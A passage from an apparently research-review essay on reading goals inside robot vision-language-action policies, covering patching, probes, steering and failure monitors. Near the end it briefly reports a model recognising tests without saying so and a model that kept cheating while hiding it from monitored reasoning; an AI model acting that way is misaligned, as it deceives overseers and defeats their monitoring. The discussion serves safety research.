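They then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the patched arm went to the old position, where it grasped nothing or picked up whatever block was there. The unpatched policy went to the object's new position, so this policy did use its cameras to find objects, and the fixed coordinates came from the recording. The physical replays also reused the random numbers from which π0.5 generates each movement, which made them even closer to simply repeating the recorded movements.

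A more abstract goal may be represented earlier, in the vision-language part. When Grant and colleagues left the instruction blank and edited the activity at the positions where its words would have been, the robot again chose the right task in four of the five VLAs. Random edits of the same kind and edits taken from the wrong task did not have this effect. The exception was OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate vision-language pathway. Grant and colleagues also cite two other studies that changed which object π0.5 picked up by altering its internal activity.

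### Targets that a probe can find and the arm ignores

A goal that an analyst can find in the vision-language part of a policy may still not control the arm. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, repeated the butter-and-soup experiment with newer policies, two of them trained to predict video as well as actions. They kept the scene fixed and asked for a different object that was visible and within reach. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the arm reached for each object.

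| Policy | Setting | Requested object | Original target |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Simulation | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Simulation | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Fast-WAM | Simulation | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | Simulation | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5 | Real arm | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7 | Real arm | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Probes on π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly. For example, a probe would have output "butter" when butter was requested, even as the arm picked up the soup.

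Jiang and colleagues trained the probes on activity at the positions of the instruction's own words, which makes this result less surprising than it sounds. The network is unlikely to erase the word "butter" at those positions, so recovering it there is not very different from reading the instruction. Probing the action expert would be a harder test, especially if the analyst checked whether the probe predicted the requested object or the one the arm took.

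The policies did make some use of language. Replacing the instruction with an unrelated sentence cut π0.5's success on the original task from 98% to 65% in the same set of scenes. But by a measure based on attention, instruction words supplied only about a quarter of what its action expert drew from its inputs in simulation, and a tenth on the real arm. In one example, when the instruction changed from tomato sauce to barbecue sauce, the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce. Training on the robot's own tasks had also made the activity at the instruction's positions vary more with the scene and less with the target. Jiang and colleagues say that none of this establishes a cause.

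Wulff and Cangelosi come closer to establishing causes because they patched the action experts directly. Over 10,000 steps of recorded demonstrations, they replaced words with synonyms or broader terms, reversed directions, named objects that weren't in the scene, or deleted the instruction. In GR00T N1.7, reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the predicted movement, while an absent object had hardly more effect than a synonym. Yet reversing a direction changed the overall pattern of activity very little, so an analyst looking for the largest internal changes would have missed some of the words that most affected the movement.

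Their measure compares every prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that "right" moved the arm away from the demonstrated path, but not whether the arm moved to the right.

### Steering and failure alarms

Partial readings can still be useful. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, used them to adjust how a robot moves. Each neuron in certain layers adds a fixed vector to the network's activity, and comparing that vector with the network's vocabulary reveals which words it favours. The researchers picked groups of neurons that favoured words such as "slow" or "fast" and held them at a high value. In simulation, the "fast" groups made the arm move 28% further on average than the "slow" groups.

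On a real robot arm, the "slow" and "low" interventions had the intended effect, more so than adding the same words to the instruction. The "fast" and "high" interventions had no apparent effect. In the speed test, the researchers computed the actions for each version but had the robot carry out only the normal ones, so they didn't see what the slower movements would have led to. None of the interventions changed what the arm was trying to fetch.

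Monitoring asks less of a reading, because an alarm only has to predict failure and needn't identify its cause. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P^2*, trained a probe to estimate how much of a task remains. In a successful demonstration of $T$ steps, the correct answer at step $t$ is $1-t/T$, so nobody has to label anything by hand. At run time, the monitor compares the probe's estimate $\hat\zeta_t$ with what would be normal for a run of average length $\mu_T$:

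$$s_t=\hat\zeta_t-\left(1-\frac{t}{\mu_T}\right)$$

If successful runs take 200 steps on average, a quarter of the task should remain at step 150. An estimate of 0.6 would then give a score of 0.35 (0.6 − 0.25). The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this on 600 simulated runs of π0.5, half of them failures. They compared it with SAFE, a classifier that reads the same internal activity but also needs failed runs for training, and with Robometer, a separate 4-billion-parameter vision-language model that watches the video. The table shows how many failures each method caught by the end of the run, with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of successful runs.

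| Monitor | Failures caught (%) | Time per check (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 64 | 0.026 |
| SAFE, simpler version | 77 | 0.12 |
| SAFE, version with memory | 72 | 0.18 |
| Robometer | 33 | 550 |
| Robometer, trained further on these tasks | 72 | 550 |

The probe's main advantages are that it is fast and needs no examples of failure. However, it detected failures late, catching only 19% of them by halfway through the run. It would also raise many false alarms on a reliable robot. If 50 out of 1,000 attempts failed, it would catch 32 of the failures and interrupt about 48 attempts that were going well.

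On a real arm, the results varied widely by task. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the chance that the probe rated a moment after a failure higher than a moment of normal operation, so guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a few spilled beans barely change the image. They give an average of 0.78, but the six task scores they list average 0.72. With 20 runs per task, individual scores are unreliable. When the probe had trained only on other tasks, it scored 0.84 on the coffee beans.

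A progress probe also can't show whether the robot is doing the right task. An arm that smoothly fetches the soup after a request for butter might still appear to be on schedule.

Ahmed and colleagues' alarm gives more information because an engineer can see which concepts set it off. It computes a weighted sum of how long each named feature has been on and how often it switches. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, and the feature for closing was on while the one for "gripper near the bowl" stayed off, the likely cause is a premature decision to close rather than a misjudged position.

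The researchers tested the alarm in simulation with π0.5, after moving objects until 30% of attempts failed. It caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 3% of successful runs. A monitor that used the raw activity caught 95% of failures and raised twice as many false alarms. The encoder processes many vectors at every step, so this method should take more compute than a single weighted sum, though far less than running a second large model.

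Failures were much harder to catch on the real robot. Operators stopped a failing attempt after about two seconds, which left little to detect, and the main version of the alarm was not reliably better than chance. The best variant caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a stove, with one false alarm. Even in simulation, the explanations were weaker than the alarms. For OpenVLA, a language model that wrote a note from the features named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 simulated cases.

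### How much of a network anyone can read

Named features also cover only part of what a policy computes. Ahmed and colleagues cite an earlier study in which at most one feature in ten was general, while most responded to a handful of episodes or scenes. They attribute this to averaging the vectors from all positions before fitting the autoencoder, and found many general features without averaging. Grant and colleagues also found that averaging can remove information a policy needs. When they replaced the activity of π0.5's action positions with a copy rebuilt from their average, success fell from 90% to 3%. The copy captured more than 95% of the variation, but the rest evidently included information needed to control the arm.

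Researchers who study language models have had the same difficulty on a larger scale. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

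Lindsey argues that partial readings are worth having because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who check only the text will miss more. Translating internal activity into words has proved easier than explaining it fully, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents one such method, in which one language model describes an activity vector in text and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text. Used on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method found signs that the model recognised some situations as tests without saying so. It might carry over to the vision-language part of a robot policy, but may be harder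 to apply to an action expert, which isn't trained to produce text.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether networks are so hard to read. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons in image and language models make sense without an autoencoder.

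### Compared with a goal built into the policy

Reading goals after training is clearly the better approach for performance. A progress probe adds less than 0.1% to the time the TacitVLA policies take to choose an action, whereas writing out a description more than tripled their latency. But reading goals this way makes more work for the analyst, who needs labels for every concept and may have to refit the tools whenever the policy's training changes.

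Built-in goal representations can cover a wider range of goals than methods that read goals from an unconstrained policy. A policy that writes out its subtask can name an object that no analyst anticipated, whereas a probe tests for only one thing, and Ahmed and colleagues' features can be labeled only from a list drawn up in advance. Richens and colleagues' theorem gives some assurance that a versatile policy contains a model of the world, but not that the policy's current goal is stored in one convenient place.

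It is harder to compare how confident a reader can be in each method. A strict bottleneck guarantees that the action depends on the readable layer, which no probe can do. But most policies with written goals also let information bypass the goal, so the reader has to intervene to test whether the goal affects the action, just as with a probe. Overwriting a sentence is easy. Clamping a feature takes more skill, and the effect may not match the feature's name. In OpenVLA, clamping moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, clamping a feature that was normally active before the arm moved in one direction made it move in the opposite direction. The feature's name was useful for predicting the arm's movement but would have misled anyone using the feature to control it.

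A probe that reads a policy's internal goals but plays no part in training puts no pressure on the policy to look right. Written goals lack this protection. When Google's penalty accidentally covered a model's written reasoning, the model mentioned its cheating less but kept cheating. Developers would lose the probe's protection if they began to reward the policy for satisfying it.
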